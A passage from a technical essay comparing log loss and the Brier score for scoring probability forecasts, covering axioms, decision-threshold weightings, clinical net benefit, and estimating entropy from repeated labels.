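The guarantee limits the other losses, but they may still rank forecasts differently. Suppose the truth is 0.01 and the engineer must choose between a model that forecasts 0.0001 and one that forecasts 0.03. Their excess log losses are about 0.036 and 0.009 nats, so the engineer picks the model that forecasts 0.03. Its excess Brier score is 0.0004, about four times that of the rejected model. Pinsker's inequality holds for both models by a wide margin.

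A small excess Brier score also guarantees a small excess error rate for yes-or-no guesses based on the forecast. If the true probability is p and the forecast q falls on the wrong side of 0.5, the guess is wrong more often than the best guess by |2p − 1|, which is at most 2|p − q|. The excess error rate is therefore at most twice the square root of the excess Brier score, so an engineer who cares only about the error rate doesn't need log loss to get a guarantee.

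### Symmetry

The main theorem in favor of the Brier score comes from the economist Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*. He wanted a way to compare theories that make probabilistic predictions, and he proved that four axioms together single out the Brier score, up to a change of scale and zero point:

- Relabeling the outcomes does not change the score.
- Adding an extra outcome with a forecast probability of zero does not change the score.
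- The score is strictly proper.
- The divergence is symmetric, a condition Selten called neutrality.

Log loss satisfies the first three axioms, so the case for the Brier score rests on neutrality. Selten argued that if exactly one of two theories is right and nobody knows which, it is only fair to count the wrong theory as equally far from the truth, whichever theory that is.

Suppose the two theories give an event probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001:

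| Truth | Forecast | Excess log loss (nats) | Excess Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.036 | 0.000098 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.000098 |

Under log loss, underestimating the risk by a factor of 100 costs nearly four times as much as overestimating it by the same factor.

For two outcomes, Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that only the quadratic loss has a symmetric divergence. Symmetry requires the average slope of the entropy curve between any two points to equal the mean of its slopes at those points. Apart from straight lines, only parabolas have this property.

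With more than two outcomes, symmetry alone doesn't single out the Brier score. Waghmare and Ziegel show that, under mild conditions, the losses with symmetric divergences are exactly the kernel scores, a family in which the user first chooses how far apart any two outcomes are. The Brier score treats all pairs of different outcomes as equally far apart. If a draw is closer to a win than a defeat is, the natural choice is the ranked probability score, which adds up squared errors in cumulative probabilities. For MacKay's football match, this gives 0.29 for the 50/30/20 forecast and about 0.20 for 55/45/0. The second person therefore scores better, as under log loss, and the divergence is still symmetric.

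McCutcheon rejects neutrality because it is not preserved when events are combined. Let A and B be independent events with true probabilities of 1/4 and 1/2. One forecaster says 1/2 for both, and the other says 1/4 for both, so each is right about one event and wrong by 1/4 about the other. They have the same excess Brier score when the events are scored separately. When the four joint outcomes are scored instead, the expected Brier score is 48/64 for the first forecaster and 49/64 for the second, so the second is now worse although neither has made a new mistake. Anyone content to score events separately can ignore this objection, as well as the New York and Tokyo example.

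A more direct reason to doubt neutrality is that one of the two errors takes fewer observations to detect than the other. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average amount by which each observation raises the logarithm of the odds in favor of the true theory. If the true probability is 0.01 and the rival theory puts it at 0.0001, it takes about 127 observations on average for the evidence to reach 100 to 1 in favor of the truth. If the two probabilities are swapped, it takes about 485. So in terms of evidence, the wrong theory is farther from the truth in the first case. Selten's neutrality condition is reasonable if distance means the gap between two probabilities, but the axiom does not justify measuring distance that way.

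### Penalties without a limit

The Brier score for a yes-or-no question never exceeds 1, while log loss has no maximum. Selten complained that log loss makes it "an unforgivable sin" to give zero probability to something extremely improbable that then happens. He also objected to its sensitivity to differences between tiny probabilities. He pointed out that a theory rarely gives good grounds for saying 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻¹⁰, yet the difference could decide which of two theories scores better.

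McCutcheon answers that the difference hardly matters on average. Suppose a coin has a true probability of 10⁻⁵ of landing neither heads nor tails, for example on its edge. A forecaster who gives that outcome a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ has an excess expected log loss of only about 0.001 nats, because the outcome almost never happens.

That deals with long-run averages, but Selten's worry applies to finite records. If the coin does land on its edge, this forecaster's log loss on that toss is about 115 nats, as much as the total for 166 yes-or-no questions with forecasts of 0.5. In a contest with 100 questions, that one toss would determine the forecaster's rank. Under the Brier score, with squared errors summed over all the outcomes, it would add about as much to the total score as three yes-or-no forecasts of 0.5.

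Log loss gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero if the event happens. MacKay defends this as an accurate description of the position of a gambler who stakes everything on an event not happening and is bankrupt when it does. Under Bayes' rule, too, any theory that gave zero probability to an event that occurs is refuted, and later success can't restore it. Statisticians therefore advise against forecasts of exactly 0 or 1, which is known as Cromwell's rule. McCutcheon adds that following the rule has little downside, since a forecast of one in a trillion has a log loss of only about 40 bits if the event happens.

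The defense of the infinite penalty is convincing when the forecaster literally means zero. But people who enter "0%" often mean "less than half a percent", and an infinite loss then penalizes them for rounding, which is one reason for clipping. Even Shuford and his colleagues, whose theorem is the main formal argument for log loss, asked how a teacher could give a student a score of minus infinity.

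### Errors of equal size

Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, compared forecasts that miss the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions. If the true probability is 0.7, forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8 both have an excess Brier score of 0.01, but their excess log losses are about 0.022 and 0.028 nats. Machete proved that, for two outcomes, the higher-entropy forecast in such a pair always has the lower expected log loss, unless the true probability is exactly 0.5. The spherical score, another strictly proper loss, is instead lower for the more confident forecast.

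Log loss can even be lower for the forecast that is further from the true probability. If the true probability is still 0.7, a forecast of 0.79 is closer than a forecast of 0.6 but has a slightly higher excess log loss (0.0223 nats compared with 0.0216). The asymmetry is much larger for rare events. If the true probability is 0.01, forecasts of 0.0001 and 0.0199 are equally far from it, but the lower forecast has about twelve times the excess log loss.

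Whether this counts against log loss depends on what a forecast is for. The economist Daniel Friedman argued in 1979 and 1983 that a loss should always favour the forecast closer to the truth by some measure of distance. He proved that the Brier score does so. According to Bickel, Robert Nau replied in 1985 that this requirement adds only a kind of consistency in how forecasts are ordered, and that it is hard to justify why everyone should want it.

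### What the axioms can settle

With three or more outcomes, no loss satisfies both locality and neutrality, because locality requires log loss, whose divergence is not symmetric. The theorems let anyone who is certain of one axiom choose a loss, but they don't show which axiom to give up. For yes-or-no questions, locality doesn't rule out any loss, so the remaining choice is between a loss that adds up across events and one that treats overestimates and underestimates alike.

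All of the axioms also assume that forecasters try to minimize their expected loss. Forecasters who dislike risk may shade their reports toward even odds under any proper loss. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler calculated in 1971 that a forecaster with one particular attitude to risk, scored by the quadratic rule, would report about 0.64 while believing 0.9. Bickel modeled a different, widely used form of risk attitude and found that the distortion was usually small and in many situations smallest under log loss, which is a practical point in its favor.

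Savage thought that any reason to choose one proper loss over another must come from how real forecasters fall short of the ideal, and Machete takes this remark as a starting point. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper losses can rank imperfect forecasters differently even after infinitely many forecasts, so more data won't settle the choice. Someone has to judge which errors do more harm, and that depends on the decisions people make with the forecasts.

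## What each loss assumes about the costs of decisions

People who use a probability forecast to decide whether to act can disagree about which mistake is worse. Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger (2015), in *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification*, imagine a storm forecast for a coastal town. A fisherman who goes out in a storm could lose his equipment or his life, but if he stays in port and no storm comes, he loses only a day's catch. For a restaurant owner, a false alarm is worse. Cutting staff for a storm that never arrives loses money, while an unforeseen storm drives tourists into a fully staffed restaurant.

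Suppose a false alarm costs someone c, a miss costs 1 − c, and a correct decision costs nothing. If the storm has probability p, the expected cost is (1 − p)c for acting and p(1 − c) for not acting. Acting has the lower expected cost when p is greater than c, so c is the person's threshold. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so someone for whom a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm has a threshold of 0.05. Elliott and colleagues give the fisherman a threshold of 0.25 and the restaurant owner one of 0.75, so at a forecast of 0.4 the fisherman stays in port and the restaurant owner keeps a full staff.

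### Adding up the costs

Let w(c) be the weight on people with threshold c, which reflects how many of them there are and how much they have at stake. If the forecast is q and the event happens, everyone with a threshold above q has failed to act and bears a cost of 1 − c. The total is

∫ (1 − c) w(c) dc, from c = q to c = 1.

If every threshold has a weight of 1, this is the area of a right triangle whose base and height are both 1 − q. The area is (1 − q)²/2, half the Brier score. If the weight is 1/(c(1 − c)), the factor 1 − c cancels, leaving the integral of 1/c from q to 1, which is −ln q, the log loss.

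If the event doesn't happen, everyone whose threshold c is below q has acted needlessly, at a cost of c each. The same two weights give total costs of q²/2 and −ln(1 − q).

Apart from technical conditions, every proper loss for yes-or-no questions is a weighted total of this kind. Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, were looking for ways to score students' stated confidence in their answers, and they found the condition that such a score must meet. Write L₁(q) for the loss if the event happens and L₀(q) for the loss if it doesn't. The expected loss must have zero slope when the forecast equals the truth, so

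q L₁′(q) + (1 − q) L₀′(q) = 0.

It follows that −L₁′(q)/(1 − q) and L₀′(q)/q both equal w(q). The interpretation of w(q) used here, as a weight on decisions with different costs, comes from *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (Schervish, 1989).

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) restates the result for machine-learning researchers, but its theorem omits a factor of 2, equating the average cost under equal weights with the Brier score instead of half the Brier score. For example, if an event happens after a forecast of 0, the Brier score is 1, but the average cost of the misses is 1/2. The factor appears in the last line of the paper's proof of a more general version, and omitting it from the theorem doesn't change any ranking.

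### Why the weight is the curvature of the entropy

Someone with threshold c who knows the true probability p has an expected cost of (1 − p)c or p(1 − c), whichever is smaller. Plotted against p, this cost is a tent that rises with slope 1 − c until p = c and then falls with slope −c, so its slope drops by exactly 1 at the peak. The entropy is the total of these tents over all thresholds, weighted by w(c), so its slope falls at the rate w(c) at p = c. This weight is 2 everywhere for the full Brier score and 1/(c(1 − c)) for log loss, as calculated earlier.

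Divergence has a similar interpretation. Forecasting q when the truth is p changes the decisions only of people whose threshold c lies between the two, and each of them loses the distance between p and c. Confusing 0.01 with 0.0001 therefore misleads the same people in either direction, but their losses differ. If the truth is 0.01, people with the lowest thresholds lose the most, while if it is 0.0001, those with thresholds near 0.01 do. Log loss gives the lowest of these thresholds the most weight, so it penalizes underestimating the risk more than overestimating it. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so it penalizes both errors equally.

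### The weight on low thresholds

Integrating w(c) over a range gives the weight that each loss puts on it:

| Thresholds | Brier score | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 50% | 0.80 | 2.20 |
| 1% to 10% | 0.18 | 2.40 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.018 | 2.31 |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.0018 | 2.30 |

Log loss gives slightly more weight to people who would act once a risk reaches some threshold between 1% and 10% than to people whose threshold is between 10% and 50%. The Brier score gives the first group less than a quarter of the weight it gives the second. The first group gets 26% of the total weight on thresholds between 1% and 99% under log loss, and 9% under the Brier score.

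Each further tenfold step toward zero adds about 2.3 to the log loss column, so the total has no limit. A forecast of 0 therefore gets an infinite penalty if the event happens. Nobody will have acted on that forecast, not even the people who would have acted on the tiniest risk, and log loss gives those people unlimited total weight.

Both losses are symmetric, giving a threshold of 95% as much weight as one of 5%. Elliott and colleagues see no obvious reason why this should suit every problem, and it seems a poor fit for disasters. They show that a forecaster can instead choose the weights first and derive the loss from them. For example, a weight of 1/c on each threshold c favors people who fear missing an event. If q is the forecast probability, this weight produces a proper loss of q − 1 − ln q if the event happens and q if it doesn't.

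With enough data, a model that can represent the true probabilities will learn them under any strictly proper loss. If the model is too simple to represent them, it will get some probabilities wrong, and the choice of loss influences which users make worse decisions as a result. Elliott and colleagues conclude that a forecaster who picks a loss implicitly favors some users over others.

### A clinical objection

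Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, argued that doctors should not use the Brier score to decide which test or model to adopt. In one of their examples, cancer has spread to nearby lymph nodes in 20% of surgical patients. Removing the nodes does relatively little harm, but missing the spread leads to a recurrence, so a surgeon should remove them even when the probability of spread is low. A sensitive test detects 95% of cases but correctly clears only 50% of patients without spread, while a specific test detects only 50% of cases but correctly clears 95% of patients without spread.

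They compared the tests by net benefit, where higher is better. Net benefit is the share of all patients treated correctly minus c/(1 − c) times the share treated unnecessarily.

| Measure | Sensitive test | Specific test |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, reading results as 0 or 1 | 0.410 | 0.140 |
| Brier score, using calibrated probabilities | 0.139 | 0.117 |
| Log loss, using calibrated probabilities (nats) | 0.418 | 0.393 |
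| Net benefit at a 5% threshold | 0.169 | 0.098 |
| Net benefit at a 20% threshold | 0.090 | 0.090 |

The specific test has the better Brier score, although the sensitive one is clearly better for a surgeon with a threshold of 5%. Assel and colleagues did not calculate log loss, but it ranks the tests the same way, so replacing the Brier score with log loss would not resolve their objection. They found a similar problem with two miscalibrated models. The model that underestimated risk had the better Brier score (0.154 against 0.171), but the one that overestimated it had the higher net benefit at the 5% threshold (0.158 against 0.148).

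Assel and colleagues attribute the problem to prevalence, since most patients have no spread and the specific test therefore makes fewer mistakes overall. Flores and colleagues attribute it to averaging over thresholds that no doctor would use. The figures fit this second explanation, because the sensitive test has the higher net benefit only at thresholds below 20%, and the Brier score puts four fifths of its weight above that. Log loss shifts weight toward low thresholds, but not enough to reverse the ranking.

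The objection applies only to clinical choices. Assel and colleagues say they use the Brier score themselves in the early stages of building a model. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* likewise recommends reporting it alongside other measures, such as net benefit for clinical usefulness.

### Restricting the range of thresholds

Flores and colleagues keep the averaging but confine it to thresholds between two plausible limits, a and b. The calculation is simple. An analyst clips the forecast into that range, computes the usual loss, and subtracts the loss that a perfect forecast would have after the same clipping. If the event happens and the clipped forecast is r, the restricted losses are

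- (1 − r)² − (1 − b)² for the Brier score;
- ln b − ln r for log loss.

(Their printed formula for the restricted log loss lacks a minus sign. Anyone who copied it into a program would rank the models backward.)

By the same reasoning, an engineer who clips forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999 before computing log loss ignores decision-makers whose threshold for acting is outside that range.

Restricted losses are proper but not strictly proper. With limits of 5% and 20%, forecasts of 0.3 and 0.9 receive the same loss, because anyone whose threshold for acting lies between those limits would act on either forecast. For the two lymph-node tests, Flores and colleagues report restricted Brier scores over this range of 0.12 for the sensitive test, which the surgeon prefers, and 0.18 for the specific one, so the better score goes to the surgeon's choice. Their rerun of the prediction models is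 less convincing, because a model that underestimates risk gets a better ordinary Brier score than the well-calibrated version. This contradicts the original figures and can't happen on average with a proper loss.

Their main example is tamoxifen, a drug that doctors prescribe to prevent breast cancer in women at raised risk. Guidelines disagree about how high the risk should be to justify prescribing it. The historical standard was 1.66%, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends 3%, and other sources use 2%. Flores and colleagues compared two logistic regression models with two models built by XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees. They trained one of the XGBoost models to use an internal threshold of 2%.

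| Loss | Three ordinary models | Adjusted XGBoost model |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.0263 | 0.0415 |
| Log loss | 0.155 to 0.156 | 0.193 |
| Brier score, 1.66% to 3% | 0.000662 | 0.000545 |
| Log loss, 1.66% to 3% | 0.0153 | 0.0123 |

The adjusted model is the worst by both ordinary losses and the best by both restricted ones. Here the range of thresholds matters far more than the choice between log loss and the Brier score. Between 1.66% and 3%, the log loss weight falls only from 61 to 34, so the two restricted losses are nearly multiples of each other.

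The adjusted model's lead is less impressive than it looks because the three ordinary models did poorly. Giving the drug to every woman would score at most 0.00062 on the restricted Brier score and 0.0137 on the restricted log loss, better than all three. Acting on calibrated forecasts can never do worse than treating everyone, whatever the threshold, so the ordinary models must have been miscalibrated in this range. Recalibrating them might have closed much of the gap with the adjusted model.

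Restricting the range still leaves a choice of how to weight the thresholds inside it. Flores and colleagues fix the harm of an untreated case and let the burden of treatment vary between patients, whereas net benefit fixes the benefit of treating a true case. Averaging net benefit evenly over thresholds is equivalent to using a weight of 1/(1 − c) at threshold c, which defines another proper loss. This weight is nearly constant over a range such as 5% to 20%, so the choice matters little there, but it makes a large difference for thresholds near 1.

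### What researchers report

To find out which measures researchers use, Flores and colleagues also had a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML (machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health). Among the papers with yes-or-no classifiers, 55.8% at ICML and 61.3% at FAccT reported accuracy, the share of correct classifications. At CHIL, 33.6% reported accuracy and 78.8% reported AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Fewer than 15% of papers used a proper loss, such as log loss or the Brier score, for evaluation. The team checked only a handful of papers by hand, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between proper losses and the more common measures is wide.

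Accuracy is a more extreme choice than either loss because it uses a single threshold. When the cutoff for a positive classification is 0.5, accuracy puts all the weight on people who consider a miss and a false alarm equally bad. AUC averages over thresholds if the model is calibrated, but the statistician David Hand showed in 2009 that the weights come from the model's own forecasts. AUC can therefore evaluate two models on different mixtures of decisions.

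A lower proper loss does not always mean higher accuracy either. With two classes, a forecast that gives the correct class more than 0.5 always has a lower loss than one that gives it less. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) discusses how this fails with three or more classes. A forecast of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 that narrowly favors the correct class has a summed Brier score of 0.653, while one of 0.51, 0.49 and 0 that narrowly favors a wrong class over the correct one scores 0.520. The second forecast also has the lower log loss.

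### Training for decisions not yet known

A developer often can't know who will use a model's forecasts or what thresholds they will apply. Gans (*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, 2026) argues that the developer should usually train the model with a proper loss and let users apply their own costs afterward. Gans also proves that, under certain conditions, forecasts from a model trained on log loss are at least as useful for every later decision as forecasts from one trained on the Brier score.

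The proof takes into account the difficulty of learning. Suppose half of all cases are positive. A model that has learned nothing forecasts 0.5 every time, while a better one might divide the cases into a group at 0.3 and a group at 0.7. Spreading out calibrated forecasts like this can't raise anyone's expected cost, because each person's tent-shaped cost curve is concave. But learning to separate the groups takes data, computing time and a more complex model. Training balances this difficulty against the reduction in average entropy.

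An entropy with more curvature falls further for the same spread. In natural units, Shannon entropy has more curvature than Brier entropy at every probability. If learning is equally difficult under both losses, log loss therefore justifies at least as much spread.

This comparison depends on the units. Multiplying the Brier score by k gives its entropy a curvature of 2k, while the curvature of Shannon entropy in nats is only 4 at p = 0.5. Shannon entropy therefore has at least as much curvature at every p only if k is at most 2. Brier's original score, which sums over both outcomes, has k = 2 and just meets this condition. Scaled Brier entropy fails it, even when Shannon entropy is in bits.

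The conclusion itself can then reverse. Suppose a model assigns half the cases a forecast of 0.5 − δ and half a forecast of 0.5 + δ, and the difficulty of learning is 20δ⁴. Choosing the best δ for each loss gives:

| Units | Forecasts after training on log loss | Forecasts after training on the Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Nats and (q − y)² | 0.27 and 0.73 | 0.34 and 0.66 |
| Both entropies scaled to peak at 1 | 0.21 and 0.79 | 0.18 and 0.82 |

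Log loss produces the more useful forecasts in the first row, and the Brier score does in the second. Gans acknowledges that rescaling a loss can overturn this result, because it has the same effect as changing the difficulty of learning. Engineers normally tune learning rates and complexity penalties for each loss, which also changes the balance between the loss and the difficulty of learning, so we can't use the theorem to predict which of two well-tuned models will be more useful. Log loss keeps a little of its advantage under any rescaling, because Shannon entropy always has greater curvature than Brier entropy near 0 and 1.

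The proof also assumes that one of the two trained models is at least as good as the other for every user. This assumption fails for the lymph-node tests, because the sensitive test is better at some thresholds and the specific test is better at others. The proof also assumes that users act correctly on the probabilities they receive. Gans cites a 2023 study in which radiologists often overrode confident, well-calibrated AI predictions with their own less accurate judgments.

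Gans's prediction can be tested on a particular pair of models. For any cutoff k, an engineer can average the amount by which a model's calibrated forecasts exceed k, counting zero for forecasts below it. If the prediction holds, the model trained on log loss will have an average at least as high as the other model's at every cutoff. If each model has the higher average at some cutoffs, neither is better for every decision.

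## Estimating each entropy from repeated labels

With only one doctor's reading per scan, the ambiguous and clear-cut groups in the X-ray example look the same, so nobody can tell aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. A second, independent reading of each scan separates the groups. Two doctors never disagree on the clear-cut scans, but they disagree on half of the ambiguous ones, where yes–yes, yes–no, no–yes and no–no are equally common.

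### Disagreement and Brier entropy

If each doctor says yes to a scan with probability p, two independent doctors disagree with probability

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

The scaled Brier entropy is twice this probability. An engineer can therefore estimate a group's mean scaled Brier entropy by collecting two readings of each scan, finding the share of scans on which the readings differ, and doubling it. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, whatever the true probabilities are.

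Pairs of labels also give the epistemic part, through the variance of p. The chance that both doctors say yes is the mean of p², and subtracting the square of the overall yes rate gives the variance. In the earlier group of scans, with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, two doctors disagree 18% of the time and each says yes half the time. This gives the same split as before, 0.36 aleatoric and 0.64 epistemic.

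For a single scan the estimate is always 0 or 2, so it is useful only as an average. The average can still help us draw conclusions about individual cases. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, imagine flipping each of many coins twice and getting the four possible results equally often. Almost all the coins must then be fair, since a mixture of biased coins would produce more matching pairs. A coin that landed heads twice is therefore probably fair, even though its two flips alone would suggest that it is biased.

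With k labels per input, s of them yes, the engineer can use every pair of labels, and the share that disagree is 2s(k − s)/(k(k − 1)). With more than two classes, two labels differ with probability 1 − Σ pⱼ², which is the Gini impurity. The labels must always be independent. If the second doctor has seen the first one's notes, the two will agree too often and the aleatoric part will look too small. Some outcomes, such as whether a patient recovers, happen only once, so no second label exists.

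### The bias of Shannon entropy estimates

No similar formula exists for Shannon entropy. Suppose an engineer uses any rule to estimate the entropy from k labels for an input. A particular sequence with s yes labels has probability pˢ(1 − p)ᵏ⁻ˢ, so the expected value of the estimate is a polynomial in p of degree k or less. Brier entropy, 4p − 4p², is such a polynomial. Shannon entropy is not, because its slope is infinite at p = 0 and a polynomial's slope never is. So no rule that uses a fixed number of labels can be unbiased for every p. *Bias Analysis in Entropy Estimation* makes the same distinction between whole-number powers of p above 1, which have unbiased estimates, and fractional powers, which do not.

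The obvious workaround is the plug-in estimate, which treats the observed share of yes labels as if it were p. Its average value is too low:

| Labels per input | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.180 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.832 | 0.316 | 0.036 |
| 10 | 0.923 | 0.385 | 0.046 |
| 50 | 0.985 | 0.454 | 0.066 |
| True Shannon entropy (bits) | 1 | 0.469 | 0.081 |

The equation that splits total uncertainty into two parts also explains this bias. Write p̂ for the share of yes labels in a snapshot. Since p̂ varies around p from one snapshot to the next,

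G(p) = mean of G(p̂) + mean of D(p̂‖p).

The plug-in estimate includes only the first term on the right, so it is too low by the second term and counts the random variation between snapshots as epistemic uncertainty.

Plug-in estimates of Brier entropy are also too low on average, but the shortfall is 1/k of the true value for every p, so multiplying by k/(k − 1) corrects it. For Shannon entropy, the fraction depends on p. With ten labels, the estimate is on average 8% too low at p = 0.5, 18% at p = 0.1 and 43% at p = 0.01, so no single multiplier corrects it for every p.

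Collecting more scans does not remove the bias either. Grassberger points out in *Entropy Estimates from Insufficient Samplings* that when an entropy estimate sums terms from many categories, adding terms averages out the noise, but the bias remains unless the count in each category also grows.

Letting the number of labels vary avoids the problem. Montgomery-Smith and Schürmann (2014), in *Unbiased Estimators for Entropy and Class Number*, keep drawing labels until the first one recurs. If this takes N further labels, their estimate in nats is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1), or zero if N is 1. For example, the labels yes, no, no and yes give N = 3 and an estimate of 1.5 nats. The expected value of this estimate is exactly the Shannon entropy.

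With two possible answers, the method needs three readings on average, but there is no upper limit. If doctors say yes to a scan with probability 0.001 and the first reading happens to be a yes, a second yes will take another thousand readings on average.

### Higher-order calibration

Ahdritz and colleagues developed the idea of repeated labels into a general theory. Instead of giving each scan one probability, as an ordinary model does, their higher-order predictor gives a distribution over probabilities, such as an even mixture of 0.9 and 0.1. The predictor is higher-order calibrated if the true probabilities of all the scans that receive the same prediction follow the predicted distribution. The predictor's estimate of the aleatoric part is then correct on average over those scans, under any concave entropy. They also proved the converse, that a predictor whose estimates are correct in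 this sense under every concave entropy must be higher-order calibrated.

Nobody can check this condition directly, so the paper replaces it with one that can be tested with snapshots. A predictor is kth-order calibrated if its predicted distribution over snapshots of k labels matches the real one. For k = 1 this is ordinary calibration, and as k grows it approaches full higher-order calibration.

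Their simplest procedure starts with an ordinary trained model. An engineer groups inputs that receive similar predictions and collects snapshots for a sample from each group. The collection of label shares observed in that sample then becomes the prediction for every input in the group.

Snapshots of k labels reveal the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵏ, and therefore the average of any polynomial of degree k. Ahdritz and colleagues used this to derive a guarantee for each entropy, where ε is the largest acceptable error in the aleatoric part:

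- For scaled Brier entropy (their Corollary E.8), pairs are enough. To succeed with probability 1 − δ, an engineer needs at most 128(4 ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε² pairs from a group.
- For Shannon entropy in bits (Corollary E.9), they approximate the curve by a polynomial. Topsøe's upper bound on the curve then leads to a snapshot size that grows as (1/ε)^(ln 4), or about (1/ε)^1.39. The number of snapshots grows exponentially in that quantity.

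For an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence, the Brier formula gives about 74,000 pairs, roughly a hundred times more than the engineer needs to estimate only the entropy. The entropy estimate is twice the disagreement rate, so the rate must be within 0.05 of its true value. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, guarantees this with about 740 pairs. The larger number is for estimating the whole distribution of pairs accurately, which the entropy estimate doesn't require.

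Pairs can also correct a model's existing estimates of its epistemic uncertainty. Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, add a little random noise to a model's outputs and then fit smooth curves to the pairs. With n pairs, their estimate of the calibration error is off by about 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors, and they prove that no method can improve on that rate. In a simulation with 20,000 pairs, the correction reduced the calibration error of a deliberately undertrained set of models from 0.37 to 0.04.

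They also tested the method on crowd workers' judgments of sentiment in posts about the weather. The task was to find items on which two new workers would disagree, and the probability of disagreement is proportional to Brier entropy. Among the top 5% of items, the method found 46.4 disagreements per 100, compared with 30.9 for a version that corrected only the average probability and 49.8 possible with perfect knowledge. The team had mixed the items to make the task hard for methods without information from pairs, so the margin would probably be smaller on ordinary data.

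### How much more Shannon entropy costs

Corollary E.9 gives a sufficient number of labels, but the paper doesn't show that estimating Shannon entropy requires that many. For an error of 0.1, pairs of labels are enough. Shannon entropy in bits is never below the scaled Brier entropy and never more than 0.109 above it. Adding half of this maximum gap to the scaled Brier estimate therefore gives an estimate of Shannon entropy with a bias of at most 0.055. This leaves 0.045 for sampling error, and by Hoeffding's inequality about 3,600 pairs are enough.

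Pairs can't go much further than this. Consider two groups of scans:

- In the first, 34.7% of scans have a true probability of 0.5, and the rest divide evenly between 0 and 1.
- In the second, half have a true probability of 0.096 and half have 0.904.

Both groups have a mean scaled Brier entropy of 0.347, but the mean Shannon entropy is 0.347 bits in the first group and 0.456 bits in the second. In either group, two doctors disagree about 17.4% of the scans, and when they agree, they say yes and no equally often. Pairs of readings therefore have the same distribution in both groups, so any estimate of mean Shannon entropy from pairs, however many, must be wrong by at least 0.054 bits for one group. Distinguishing the groups takes four readings per scan. Three aren't enough because three doctors are unanimous with probability 1 − 3p(1 − p), which also depends only on Brier entropy.

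The same reasoning applies to larger snapshots. *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation* (2014) explains that finding the best polynomial for a curve and finding the worst pair of indistinguishable groups are dual problems. With k labels per input, the unavoidable error is therefore the error of the best polynomial of degree k. According to *Adaptive Estimation of Shannon Entropy* (2015), that error shrinks as 1/k² for −x ln x, the function summed to give Shannon entropy, so the smallest workable snapshot grows only as 1/√ε. Reducing the error tenfold takes snapshots about 3 times as large, compared with 24 times as large under the formula in Corollary E.9.

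A drawback of small snapshots is that the best-fitting polynomials have huge positive and negative coefficients that nearly cancel, so they magnify small errors in the estimated averages of p, p² and so on. *A General Framework for Symmetric Property Estimation* (2020) gives an upper limit of 2³ᴸ for the coefficients at degree L, which is about a billion at degree 10. If an engineer uses this limit to decide how many snapshots to collect, the number grows exponentially with L.

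Larger snapshots make the polynomials unnecessary. Since ln x is at most x − 1, the divergence D(p̂‖p) is at most (p̂ − p)²/(p(1 − p)) nats. The mean of (p̂ − p)² is p(1 − p)/k, so the bias of the plug-in estimate is at most 1/k nats for every p. With 40 labels per input, the bias is at most 0.036 bits, and about 450 inputs keep the total error within 0.1. For a smaller error ε, the snapshot size grows as 1/ε and the number of snapshots as 1/ε². As ε shrinks, the snapshots in Corollary E.9 eventually become larger than these, so the exponential number of snapshots it requires comes from the method of proof. A more general theorem in the same paper also uses the observed label shares directly, and it implies that the number of labels needed grows only as a power of 1/ε.

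The table gives the labels that guarantee an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence:

| Method | Labels per input | Inputs | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, Corollary E.8 | 2 | 74,000 | 148,000 |
| Brier, Hoeffding's inequality | 2 | 740 | 1,480 |
| Shannon, pairs with a constant added | 2 | 3,600 | 7,200 |
| Shannon, sampling until the first label recurs | 3 on average | 2,900 | 8,700 |
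| Shannon, plug-in estimate | 40 | 450 | 18,000 |

Of the three methods for estimating Shannon entropy, only the recurrence method requires a number of labels that grows no faster than Brier entropy's as the target error shrinks. That number comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which gives a cruder bound than Hoeffding's but requires only the variance. For this method, the variance never exceeds about 1.45 squared bits.

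Another option is to estimate the whole spread of true probabilities and compute any entropy from that. The observed label shares estimate this spread poorly, with an error of about 1/√t + 1/√N for N inputs with t labels each, according to *Sharper Bounds for Chebyshev Moment Matching, with Applications* (2024). Tian and colleagues reduced the error to about 1/t, given enough inputs, by finding a spread that matches the estimated averages of p, p² and so on. They proved that no method can do better than 1/(4t) in the worst case, however many inputs it has. Matching averages becomes unreliable when t is large compared with the logarithm of N, because the estimates for high powers of p become too noisy. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) recommends choosing the spread that makes the observed labels most probable, which avoids this problem.

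Ahdritz and colleagues recommended Brier entropy for most practical work, largely because it needs fewer labels. They made an exception for people who specifically need Shannon entropy with a very small error and can collect large snapshots. Their advice still looks sound for anyone with two or three labels per input, who can estimate only Brier entropy to any desired precision. But the difference in the data required is much smaller than their two corollaries suggest. At an error of 0.1, Shannon entropy takes about five times as many pairs as Brier entropy, and an engineer with dozens of labels per input can reasonably estimate either.

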